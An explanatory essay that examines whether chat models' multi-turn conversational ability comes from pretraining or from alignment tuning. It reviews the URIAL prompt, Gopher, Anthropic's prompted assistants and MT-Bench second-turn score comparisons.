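# Does the conversational ability of chat models come from pretraining or from alignment tuning?

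## The question and the terms it needs

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, is a language model that answers people in conversation. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The result is called a base model. Alignment tuning, a much smaller round of training, then turns the base model into an assistant. The finished model can answer a question and continue with follow-ups, and researchers disagree about which stage to credit for that ability. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) suggested that the conversational ability of tuned models "might be largely from the base models themselves". The "might" is appropriate because their evidence was one four-turn conversation with an untuned model.

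The answer affects how developers spend a good deal of money and engineering effort. Alignment tuning takes computing power, large sets of example answers and human annotators, as Lin and colleagues point out. If they are right about conversation, a developer whose chat model loses track after a few messages should probably look for a better base model, because more example dialogues would mostly change the model's style. If they are wrong, tuning teaches conversation, and a developer can teach it badly or leave it out. The usual vocabulary does little to settle the question. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe tuning as a way to "unlock new instruction following and conversational abilities". "Unlock" suggests that the abilities were already there, but "new" suggests that they weren't.

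### From base model to chat model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining the model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training minimises

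$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the weights. There are no users, questions or answers in this expression. If a pretrained model can converse, that is because being able to converse helped it to predict text.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps essentially the same objective as pretraining, but the model now trains on example requests together with the answers an assistant should give. It also uses far less text. Meta's base model LLaMA-13B trained on a trillion tokens. Zheng and colleagues turned it into the chat model Vicuna-13B with 370 million tokens of conversations that users had shared, about a 2,700th as much.

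Preference tuning usually comes next. It trains the model on comparisons between whole answers, making it more likely to give the kind of answer that people prefer, or that a reward model imitating people's choices scores higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known version. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) says that, roughly, supervised fine-tuning teaches the format and lays the base for following instructions, while preference tuning works largely on style. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has less to do with conversation.

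The boundary between the stages is blurry. Developers often end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses selected data that may include instructions and dialogues. Lambert classes mid-training as part of post-training, the term for everything after the bulk of pretraining. But released base models have often already been through mid-training, so its effects count as pretraining when base and chat models are compared.

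Lambert shows what tuning changes by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model writes "George W. Bush", then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model of the same size, also names Bush but stops after two sentences.

Lin and colleagues found that base models given only a question tend to do one of four things: repeat the question, invent further questions, add related context, or answer in a way people don't much like, such as incoherently or not very helpfully. This is normal behavior for a model that predicts text. One question often follows another in an exam paper or a list of frequently asked questions, and a good predictor should reproduce that.

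A model can answer a first question well and still fail at the follow-up. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the base model LLaMA-13B correctly answers a multiple-choice question by saying that the money supply grows when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, it lists three variations on increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, given the same follow-up, explains effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. This one failed exchange can't show whether LLaMA-13B lacks conversational ability or has it and needs a better cue to use it.

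### A conversation as one string

A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, even after chat training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, presents this as the critical insight for understanding chat models. A conversation therefore has to be converted into a sequence of tokens before the model can continue it.

A chat template is a fixed set of markers, with rules for placing them, that shows where each turn in a conversation begins and ends and who is speaking. Suppose a person asks "What is the capital of Kenya?", the model answers "Nairobi", and the person then asks "How many people live there?" The software writes a marker before each turn to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking, and another after it to close the turn. After closing the second question, it writes the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

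The string is the model's only record of the conversation. To answer the second question, the model has to work out from the string what "there" refers to, which is the same kind of problem as working out who "she" is in a novel. But novels don't contain the markers, and the choice of markers is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model and use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes such models drastically worse. If the software leaves off the final marker, which opens the assistant's turn, a chat model may even continue the user's message.

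A chat model also has to stop at the end of its turn. It writes token by token until it produces a closing marker, and the software then returns the turn to the user. A model that never produces the marker will continue past its answer, and may well write the user's next question and answer that too. Pretraining helps somewhat, because base models already have a token for the end of a text. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples and added a new end-of-turn token, so that any meaning the existing token had acquired during pretraining wouldn't interfere.

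### Five parts of conversational ability

Conversational ability covers several skills that could easily have different origins. It helps to keep five of them apart:

- Turn-taking and stopping, which means writing one's own turn, only that turn, and ending it.
- Tracking earlier turns: knowing that "there" is Nairobi, or that the user mentioned ten messages ago that she doesn't eat meat.
- Answering follow-ups, including those that ask for a change to an earlier answer.
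- Staying consistent over the length of a conversation, both in what the model asserts and in the character it presents.
- Taking the initiative, above all by asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

There are reasons to expect different answers for turn-taking, tracking and initiative. Turn-taking in a chat template depends on arbitrary markers, so a model has to get at least those from tuning or a prompt. Tracking seems necessary for predicting long texts well, with or without tuning. The source of initiative is less clear. People in transcripts ask each other what they mean, but a tuning set made of requests and finished answers does little to train a model to do so.

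Measuring the parts separately is difficult. Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, tried a similar split on Pythia, a family of open base models, which they fine-tuned on three sets of conversations. They had GPT-4 mark the replies on turn-taking, recognising the user's intent, rhetorical structure (roughly, whether the reply coheres with what came before) and reference resolution (working out what a word such as "there" refers to). They did not include a mark for asking the user to clarify. For the largest model, all four marks rose from below 2 to around 7, and they were closely correlated across individual examples (0.90 to 0.99). Fine-tuning may improve all four skills at the same rate. But GPT-4 gave all four marks in a single response, and Chen and colleagues concede that it may not have judged them separately, which seems at least as likely. Tests designed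 to isolate one skill should therefore count for more than a judge's list of marks.

### What "comes from pretraining" could mean

In its weakest form, the claim that conversational ability comes from pretraining means only that pretraining is necessary for it. This is true, and few people would deny it, since a few hundred million tokens of chat would hardly teach an untrained network enough about the world to hold a worthwhile conversation. But it leaves most of the question open, because pretraining is also necessary for abilities that tuning plainly adds.

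A far stronger claim is that a prompt alone brings the ability out. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the model works with what pretraining gave it. But prompts also carry information, because a demonstration (an example exchange placed in the prompt for the model to imitate) shows the model what a turn looks like and where one ends. If the conversation in Lin and colleagues' paper supports any version of the claim, it supports this one.

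The remaining possibility is that a little tuning brings the ability out. Zhou and colleagues take this view of dialogue, writing that such capabilities "are learned during pretraining, and can be invoked through limited supervision". "Invoked" implies that the base model already had the skill, but success with a small amount of training shows only that the model could learn the skill easily. A Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese quickly without having known it before the lessons. Showing that the base model already had the skill requires a further argument, for instance that the training examples were too few or too unlike the test conversations to have taught what the model can now do.

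The difference matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose no prompt gets a certain base model through a ten-turn conversation, but tuning it on fifty example dialogues does. One person could conclude that the ability came from tuning, because prompting failed, and another that it came from pretraining, because so little tuning was needed.

The view about light tuning rests on a general thesis called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues write that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a forum quarrel, a recipe, a contract or a patient reply to a stranger's question, because its pretraining text included all of them. According to the hypothesis, alignment narrows that range to the patient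 reply and adds little else. Zhou and colleagues infer that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and they set out to test this. Other researchers have since tried to make the hypothesis more precise.

The hypothesis assigns format and capability to different stages of training, but conversation seems to involve both. Keeping track of whose turn it is and where the turn ends looks like format, while remembering what the user said looks like a capability. Even someone who fully accepts the hypothesis still has to decide whether each of the five parts of conversation is format or capability.

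### MT-Bench and the second-turn score

MT-Bench is the most common source of scores for multi-turn skill. Zheng and colleagues wrote its 80 two-turn conversations by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, and two kinds of general knowledge. A model answers an opening request and then a follow-up, which is worded the same regardless of the first answer. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the benchmark score is the mean of all 160 grades. The second-turn score is the mean for the 80 follow-ups alone. The researchers show GPT-4 the whole conversation when it grades a follow-up answer, because it had trouble locating the earlier answer when they split the conversation across two prompts.

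The follow-ups vary in how conversational they are. In one conversation, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A, which requires the earlier answer. In another, the user asks for the value of a cubic function at $x = 2$, then asks where the function equals zero. That second question needs only the formula from the user's first message, so it would be a single-turn maths problem if it included the formula.

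LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by the team behind the benchmark, gives scores for the two turns separately. The models are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful:

| Model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.08 | 7.81 |
| WizardLM-13B | 7.12 | 5.59 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.81 | 5.96 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.69 | 5.30 |

WizardLM-13B and Vicuna-13B are both tuned from LLaMA-13B. WizardLM scores higher than Vicuna on opening requests but lower on follow-ups, so the second-turn score adds information to the first-turn score, and the choice of tuning affects it. This doesn't show that tuning supplies the ability to handle follow-ups, because bad tuning could also damage an ability that pretraining had supplied.

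Zheng and colleagues report that, when ties are excluded, GPT-4 agrees with human experts about as often as the experts agree with each other. On second-turn answers, GPT-4's grades then match the human verdict 84% of the time, against 82% between two humans. With ties counted, the figures are 59% and 67%, so small gaps in second-turn scores deserve some suspicion. Style can also affect the grades. Tuning LLaMA-7B on 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, nearly the 6.00 it got from about 77 times as much data, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the quick gain to a style that GPT-4 grades highly. Because the score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity, a jump after tuning may be largely due to style. The judge can also become unreliable in longer exchanges. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, cites work in which a judge's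 reliability drifted from one adversarial round to the next.

Two turns are enough to test whether a model can understand a reference to an earlier message, revise its own answer or follow a new instruction that builds on an old one. They test tracking only at the shortest possible range, and they can't show whether a model stays consistent over twenty messages. They test initiative worst of all, because the follow-up arrives whatever the model says. If a model answers an ambiguous opening request with a sensible question, it never gets a reply and probably gets a low grade.

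## Holding a conversation with a base model by prompting alone

Researchers had base models holding conversations two years before Lin and colleagues published their four-turn example. In December 2021, Anthropic and DeepMind each described a similar method. They wrote the beginning of a conversation with a helpful assistant, put it in the prompt, and had the base model write the assistant's next line. Both companies also had people judge the replies over several turns, which Lin and colleagues didn't do for their conversation. The older papers are therefore arguably better evidence on this question, even though neither was written to answer it.

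### Fourteen invented conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen fictional conversations between a human and an assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before they had built any of their tests, and made the assistant polite, helpful and accurate. They put the prompt before the user's message and gave both to Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

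Ending the assistant's turn is simple because every human message in the prompt begins with the same label. A base model that has finished the assistant's reply will normally write that label next, and the software treats it as the end of the turn. The model only has to predict that the human speaks next, and doesn't need any notion of handing over to the user.

Contractors then talked to two models at once. Both models replied to every message, and the contractor picked the more helpful and honest reply. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 of these choices, typically three to five per conversation, so many were between replies to follow-up messages. The 13-billion-parameter model beat the 200-million-parameter one 87% of the time. Both had the same prompt, so the gap must come from the base models, although contractors may have been rewarding knowledge as much as conversational skill.

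Askell and colleagues also compared the fully prompted model with a version whose prompt contained one conversation instead of fourteen. Contractors preferred the one-conversation version 44% of the time at 13 billion parameters and 47% of the time at 52 billion. If the models were learning to converse from the prompt, removing thirteen of the fourteen examples would probably have lowered these figures further. But the contractors may have missed a difference. They also barely distinguished the 13-billion model from the 52-billion one, which the researchers attribute to the workers' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. The researchers didn't test a model with no conversations in its prompt, because it would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the label that ends a turn.

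Askell and colleagues illustrate how prompting a model with a text differs from training on it. A base model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list and then given no prompt won't predict 64 as the first number. Prompting with $C$ gives the model's predictions for the text that follows $C$, written $P(X \mid C)$, whereas fine-tuning on $C$ makes texts like $C$ more probable in general.

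They also built a hybrid called context distillation, which trains a model to predict without the prompt what the original predicted with it. The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original base model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $X$ is ordinary text and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second set of predictions is from the first. Contractors chose the distilled models over the prompted ones in 46% of comparisons. A distilled model has new weights and needs no prompt, so by most definitions it counts as tuned. Yet its training targets were the base model's own predictions. A change in the weights is therefore poor evidence, taken alone, that tuning taught a model something it couldn't already do.

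### Gopher, prompted and tuned

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) introduced Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters, in *Scaling Language Models*. When they gave it only the question "What am I thinking?", it wrote a first-person story about waking at night, something like a blog post about the Golden Globes, and a series of existential questions. To make it converse, they wrote a prompt of about 800 tokens that briefly described a knowledgeable and polite assistant, then showed thirteen exchanges between that assistant and a user.

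The researchers wrote both sides of those thirteen exchanges, which form one continuous conversation. When the user types gibberish, the assistant asks them to rephrase. When the user asks it to guess whom they might marry, the assistant first asks about their interests, and the user declines to say. The prompt therefore contains examples of taking the initiative and of messages that depend on earlier ones, so Gopher may be copying when it does the same.

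In the published transcripts, Gopher does many things that aren't in the prompt. In one, the user asks for the capital of the Czech Republic, then its population, then good tourist destinations "there", and Gopher suggests Prague Castle and the National Museum. Several messages later, the user asks who the first president was, without naming a country, and Gopher eventually answers Václav Havel. In another, Gopher plays Ada Lovelace for several turns and drops the role when asked.

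Gopher does worse when it has to reason about what it has already written. It writes that a Tyrannosaurus weighed up to ten tons, then that this is about three times the weight of a poodle, and two messages later that the average poodle weighs no more than 22 pounds. Rae and colleagues note that such reasoning failures are common in longer dialogues. In the Prague conversation, Gopher twice offers to look something up, which it could not do. People often make that offer in transcripts, so a text predictor may well make it too. Overall, the researchers found both successes and failures common, though they call that impression anecdotal.

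They then compared the prompted model with a tuned one. They searched the web text in Gopher's pretraining collection for passages of at least six consecutive paragraphs that alternate strictly between two speaker labels, as in printed interviews. They fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of this dialogue, about 13 times as many as were used to fine-tune Vicuna, to produce Dialogue-Tuned Gopher. At every turn, participants saw one reply from each model and chose between them. Each conversation continued with the same model's replies throughout, whichever reply the participant preferred, because a model might do better in a conversation built from its own earlier turns.

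Across 1,400 ratings, participants preferred the tuned model's reply 50% of the time when the conversation continued with the prompted model's replies, and 49% of the time when it continued with the tuned model's, plus or minus 4 points in each case. The result surprised Rae and colleagues.

The tie is evidence against the idea that a base model of this size needs more training on dialogue in general, since five billion tokens of it made no difference that participants could detect. But both models had the 800-token prompt, so the experiment measured what dialogue training adds to a good prompt. The training text consisted of interviews, some of which Gopher may have already seen. The experiment included no answers written for an assistant and no preference tuning.

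### Demonstrations chosen for each question

Researchers next compared prompted base models with chat models. For *In-Context Alignment*, Han (2023) used the 13-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2. He started with 9,716 requests that volunteers had written for an open dataset, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5-turbo. For every test question, a search program retrieved the most similar requests and placed them in the prompt with their answers, the closest match last. On average, 9.4 request-answer pairs fit within his 3,000-token limit.

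GPT-4 judged the answers to 300 test requests against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of comparisons without demonstrations and 78.4% with them. Guanaco-13B, a chat model tuned on about 9,000 examples, won 76.9%, and Meta's own Llama-2-13B-chat won 84.1%. (Guanaco started from the first Llama, so the comparison with it partly reflects a weaker base.)

Demonstrations picked at random still raised the win rate to 62.9%, about three quarters of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the demonstrations resembling the question, probably because almost any set of question-and-answer pairs indicates what kind of document the model is continuing. The first Llama, which could fit only 3.2 demonstrations in its prompt on average, reached 36.7%, so the base model and the length of the prompt seem to matter too.

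However, Han's result provides little evidence about conversation, because every test was a single request. He used GPT-3.5-turbo's answers partly to weaken the multi-turn patterns in the original dataset, and he lists multi-turn dialogue as an open question. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a tuned model, so a prompt full of its answers puts some of the product of alignment tuning into the base model's context, as URIAL's prompt does.

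### How URIAL works

URIAL is the prompt used to support the claim that conversational ability comes largely from base models. Lin and colleagues designed it after comparing base and chat models token by token and concluding that tuning changes mostly stylistic words. If so, a few examples in the right style might achieve much of what tuning does. The prompt has two fixed parts, totaling 1,011 tokens.

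The first part is a system prompt, a set of general instructions placed before any conversation. It describes the text that follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with queries under one heading and answers under another. Under these instructions, answers should be helpful, honest, well structured and engaging in tone, and the assistant may refuse some controversial requests. Lin and colleagues adapted the prompt from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat.

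Three demonstrations follow. In the first, someone asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests going to the authorities. The second asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third asks for common types of renewable energy. Lin and colleagues noticed that people often dislike plain answers, even correct ones, so they restyled the demonstration answers after ChatGPT and GPT-4. All three open with a greeting and close on a friendly note, and the two longer ones give a numbered list with details on each item.

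The user's question then goes under the query heading, and the software adds the answer heading and an opening mark for the base model to continue from. Matching marks around every query and answer in the prompt help the model start and end its answer in the right place.

For a longer conversation, the software appends the chat history as if it were more demonstrations. By the $t$-th message the base model is continuing a string made up of

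$$S,\; d_1,\; d_2,\; d_3,\; (q_1, a_1),\; \dots,\; (q_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),\; q_t,$$

where $S$ is the system prompt, $d_1$ to $d_3$ are the fixed demonstrations, and each $q$ and $a$ is a message from the user and the model's reply. Nothing in the string marks where the examples end and the real conversation begins.

Gopher's prompt was a single conversation in which later messages depended on earlier ones. URIAL's demonstrations are unrelated to each other, and the system prompt presents them as separate conversations, so none of them shows an answer that depends on an earlier exchange. If a base model prompted with URIAL still uses earlier exchanges to interpret a new message, it didn't learn this from the demonstrations, and it does so even though the format suggests that each query stands alone.

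*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) separates the effects of such a prompt's format, system prompt and examples, and finds that the examples matter most. Their exact content seems to matter less. When Lin and colleagues swapped in three different examples for the base model Mistral-7B, its average score went from 4.63 to 4.64 out of 5.

### Scores on single requests

Those scores come from 1,000 requests that Lin and colleagues assembled. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, while ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 malicious ones for safety. The average covers all six grades. In the table below, the bare template has the query and answer headings but no demonstrations.

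| Base model | Bare template | URIAL | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL closes most of the gap between the Llama-2-7B base model and its chat version, and with URIAL the two stronger base models score higher than their tuned versions. About a third of Llama-2-7B's gain comes from safety, where its grade rose from 1.57 to 4.29. On the other five grades, the base model with URIAL averages 4.34 and the chat version averages 4.36.

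The style of the demonstrations had a large effect. Ordinary demonstrations with plain answers raised Llama-2-7B's score only from 2.90 to 3.18, and even demonstrations retrieved for each question, as in Han, raised it only to 3.72. Length probably explains part of the difference, since answers averaged 87 words after the plain demonstrations and 200 after URIAL's. GPT-4 may also have given higher grades to answers that resembled its own. But the factuality grade rose too, from 3.56 with plain demonstrations to 4.16 with URIAL. URIAL's three example answers, about a thieving friend, an interrogation and renewable energy, are very unlikely to have supplied the facts for 800 other requests, so if that grade is reliable, the knowledge was already in the base model.

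On single requests, people mostly rated the answers of a strong base model with a good prompt as equal to those of the chat models of 2023. Lin and colleagues showed annotators pairs of answers to 100 requests. For Mistral-7B, 71.1% of the verdicts were ties, 20.0% favoured URIAL and 8.9% favoured the chat version. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 75.1%, 16.5% and 8.4%. URIAL won about twice as often as it lost, but so few verdicts were decisive that this lead is uncertain, and the ties are more informative.

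### Four turns about a Bloody Mary

Lin and colleagues held their conversation with Llama-2-7B, the weakest of their three base models. The user first asks for a Bloody Mary recipe. The model greets the user, lists the ingredients, gives six steps and offers further help. So far this is only a single request, and the answer closely follows the pattern of the demonstrations.

In the second message, the user asks for suggestions to make "it" more special. The model takes "it" to be the Bloody Mary and gives nine ideas, such as replacing the vodka with gin or tequila. It stays on topic but loses track of much of what it wrote earlier. It suggests serving the drink over ice and garnishing it with celery, both of which were already in its recipe. It also recommends hot sauce for extra heat, although the recipe includes Tabasco.

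The user then says that the drink is great and that friends love it, and thanks the model. The model replies in two short sentences that the user is welcome and that it is glad the user enjoyed it. This reply may be the best evidence in the conversation that the model was doing more than imitating the format of the earlier answers. Those answers, whether from the demonstrations or from the model, are all much longer and open with a greeting, so a model that only copied their format would presumably have greeted the user again and produced another list. Instead, it briefly acknowledged the thanks, which it could have learned to do from exchanges between people.

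Finally, the user asks for help naming "this drink". The model correctly identifies it as the Bloody Mary, which the user hasn't mentioned by name since the first message, and offers ten names for "your Bloody Mary". But it opens with "Hello!", as if the conversation were just starting, and most of the names are of little use to somebody who wants a new name for a customised cocktail. The second suggestion is "The Bloody Mary", and six of the others only add a word to that, as in "The Bloody Mary Deluxe".

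The prompt may have caused the repeated greeting. All three demonstrations begin with "Hi!" or "Hello!", and nothing in the format shows that the model is now several turns into a single conversation. A prompt built from one continuous conversation, like Gopher's, might well remove the greeting. The poor names look more like a limitation of a small model, but without Llama-2-7B-chat's reply to the same messages, it's unclear whether tuning would have improved them.

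That missing comparison is the main problem for the claim. This one conversation is enough to show that a base model with 7 billion parameters can stay on topic for four turns and answer follow-ups in context, with no demonstration of how to do either. But to support the word "largely" in the claim, Lin and colleagues would need to know how well the base model converses on average and how much better its chat version does. They printed GPT-4's grades beside the answers in their two other case studies but not in this one. They generally had models choose the most probable token at each step, so this is unlikely to be the best of many attempts at the same conversation, though they could still choose which conversation to print.

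The conversation was also easy because the model had to keep track of only one drink, and its name kept appearing in the string. In a harder test, the user would discuss two cocktails before asking about "the first one".

Lin and colleagues seem to have regarded the point as a side remark, giving it a short paragraph in their results and an appendix. Neither the 2023 abstract nor the nearly identical one published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, mentions multi-turn conversation. Their main claims concern knowledge, style and single requests, for which they had a thousand test cases. Follow-up questions need a similar test on both prompted and tuned models. MT-Bench provides a small one, and *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that URIAL still falls short of fine-tuning on it.

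## How prompted base models score on follow-up questions

Lin and colleagues published URIAL's scores on follow-up questions outside their paper, in AI2's *URIAL*, the accompanying code repository. It lists MT-Bench results for eleven base models with the prompt, and all of them score at least a point lower on the second turn than on the first. Llama-2-7B, the model from the Bloody Mary conversation, falls from 5.75 to 3.91. The only chat models listed are GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, so the results don't show how tuning would have changed these base models' scores.

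In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao and colleagues supply that comparison. They took scores from the repository, added some of their own, and set nine prompted base models beside chat versions from the same developers. Four of the pairs show the range:

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, chat version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, chat version |
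|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

GPT-4-Base is the untuned GPT-4, which OpenAI let the researchers use, and its chat version here is the GPT-4 of March 2023.

Across all nine pairs, the chat models lead by an average of 0.8 points on opening requests and 2.0 points on follow-ups. Two base models beat their chat versions on opening requests, but none does on follow-ups. Llama-2-7B-chat scores 5.91 on follow-ups, two points more than its prompted base model. Taken at face value, these scores count against the claim that conversational ability comes largely from pretraining.

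GPT-4-Base with URIAL and GPT-3.5-turbo score nearly the same on MT-Bench's opening requests, at 7.96 and 8.07, but on follow-ups GPT-4-Base scores 5.04 and GPT-3.5-turbo scores 7.81. Because their first-turn scores are so close, errors carried over from the first turn can't explain much of this gap. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, notes that such errors can carry over because the second turn builds on the model's own first answer.

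### Why some of the strongest base models do badly

These scores probably don't reliably measure what a base model can do, because better base models don't always score higher. Within the Llama 2 family, the second-turn score with URIAL does rise with size, from 3.91 at 7 billion parameters to 4.41 at 13 billion and 6.61 at 70 billion. But Llama-3-70B, a newer and generally stronger model than Llama-2-70B, scores 1.5 points lower on follow-ups. GPT-4-Base scores below Mistral-7B, though it seems unlikely that GPT-4-Base is worse at understanding a follow-up than a model with 7 billion parameters.

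The scores by category, which average both turns, are further evidence that GPT-4-Base does not lack ability. It scores well above Mistral-7B in maths (5.98 against 3.40) and reasoning (6.90 against 4.90), but lower in humanities (5.93 against 9.08) and writing (6.10 against 7.75), where a small model with a decent style can get high grades. Something in the setup seems to be keeping GPT-4-Base from answering as well as it could.

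The prompt is one possible explanation. Lin and colleagues developed URIAL on Llama 2 and the first Mistral-7B, and the two base models that beat their chat versions on opening requests both come from that group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the best demonstrations differ from one base model to another. They found extra demonstrations that suited a later version of Mistral-7B, then tried them on Mixtral-8x22B, a larger model. Its first-turn scores showed no clear pattern: 8.28 with no extra demonstrations, 8.36 with one, 7.79 with two and 8.58 with three.

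The second-turn gap between the chat model and the prompted base model at 70 billion parameters grew from 0.42 points for Llama 2 to 3.42 for Llama 3. About half of that growth came from a better chat model and half from a lower score for the prompted base model. Some of the newer chat model's gain also came from skills other than conversation. Llama-3-70B's chat version leads by about 3.5 points in both coding and maths, but by only 1.7 in writing and 1.1 in the science and engineering category. The widest gap is for GPT-4, which also graded the answers, so a bias toward its own style may have inflated its score.

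### Demonstrations that make each query look separate

Zhao and colleagues attribute the second-turn scores more specifically to URIAL's lack of multi-turn demonstrations. Its three example exchanges are unrelated, so a good text predictor could reasonably treat the next query as unrelated too. If the user then asks for a rewrite of the travel post with every sentence starting with A, a model that treats this as a new conversation will not connect the request to the earlier post.

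On this reading, URIAL hides some of the base model's skill, and adding single-turn demonstrations should hide more of it. To test this, the researchers gave the later Mistral-7B (version 0.2) every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations, with and without the system prompt. With more demonstrations, first-turn scores rose and second-turn scores fell. The system prompt made little difference to either.

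They then used many more demonstrations, drawn from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers that GPT-4-Turbo generated by combining randomly chosen skills. They tested up to 50 demonstrations for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, with five random samples at each size. First-turn scores improved up to about 20 or 30 demonstrations and then levelled off. Second-turn scores kept falling, eventually below those of the base models with no demonstrations. Prompt length is unlikely to be the whole cause, since the same long prompts did not lower first-turn scores.

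Perhaps the most persuasive test used a chat model, since chat models are known to be able to answer follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added the URIAL prompt to the chat version of Mistral-7B-v0.2, its second-turn score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. Its first-turn score fell about half as much, from 7.92 to 7.58. These scores are averages over three runs that differed by less than a tenth of a point. URIAL's system prompt alone hardly changed the second-turn score (7.15), so the three demonstrations caused nearly all of the drop. Because the demonstrations can lower the score of a model that can answer follow-ups, a low score for a prompted base model is weak evidence that it can't.

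Base models also seem to copy how the parts of a demonstration relate to each other. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B six well-chosen demonstrations, it scored 7.81 on opening requests. They then moved each answer along by one, so that every question in the prompt had another question's answer. The score fell to 2.13, on a scale that starts at 1. Llama-3.1-8B evidently took from the prompt that an answer need not address its question, so it could plausibly also take from URIAL that a query need not concern the previous exchange. (Mistral-7B-v0.2 fell only to 5.59 in the same test, so models differ in how literally they follow such patterns.)

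The remedy is to include example follow-up questions in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues added this experiment in April 2025 to a paper they had first published in May 2024. They took single requests and answers from SkillMix and had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each. They also extended URIAL's three demonstrations to two turns. In some prompts, they separated the single exchanges from the two-turn conversations with a tag such as "Here are 3 multi-turn examples:".

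Every prompt with two-turn demonstrations scored higher than URIAL on follow-ups. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.31 with URIAL and 6.44 when each of URIAL's demonstrations had two turns. With the original URIAL plus three two-turn demonstrations it scored 6.43, and adding the separating tag raised that to 6.71. The tag contains no example of a good answer, so this gain suggests that the model had scored lower partly because it had trouble telling where one conversation ended and the next began. Six two-turn demonstrations did no better than three, and with six the tag slightly lowered Mistral's score.

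### How much of the gap a better prompt closes

A useful way to compare these prompts is to ask how far each one moves a base model towards its chat version:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{prompted}} - s_{\text{bare}}}{s_{\text{chat}} - s_{\text{bare}}},$$

where each $s$ is a second-turn score and the bare model is the base model without a system prompt or demonstrations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the bare score is 5.17 and the chat score is 7.73, so the gap is 2.56 points. URIAL recovers $0.14 / 2.56$, or about 5%. The best two-turn prompt recovers $1.54 / 2.56$, or 60%.

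| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, second turn | Share recovered | Mistral-7B-v0.2, second turn | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 0% | 5.68 | 0% |
| URIAL | 5.31 | 5% | 5.55 | −8% |
| URIAL with two-turn demonstrations | 6.44 | 50% | 5.68 | 0% |
| URIAL plus three two-turn demonstrations | 6.43 | 49% | 5.88 | 13% |
| The same with a separating tag | 6.71 | 60% | 6.31 | 41% |
| None (chat version) | 7.73 | 100% | 7.21 | 100% |

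URIAL's own effect on second-turn scores is tiny in both models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it changes the total by 11 points over 80 answers, or about 0.14 points per answer, and the total changes by nearly as much when the judge grades the same setup twice. Yet URIAL raised Llama's first-turn score by 0.70. Probably its demonstrations improve the style of every answer but make follow-up questions harder for the model to interpret, and the two effects roughly cancel on the second turn.

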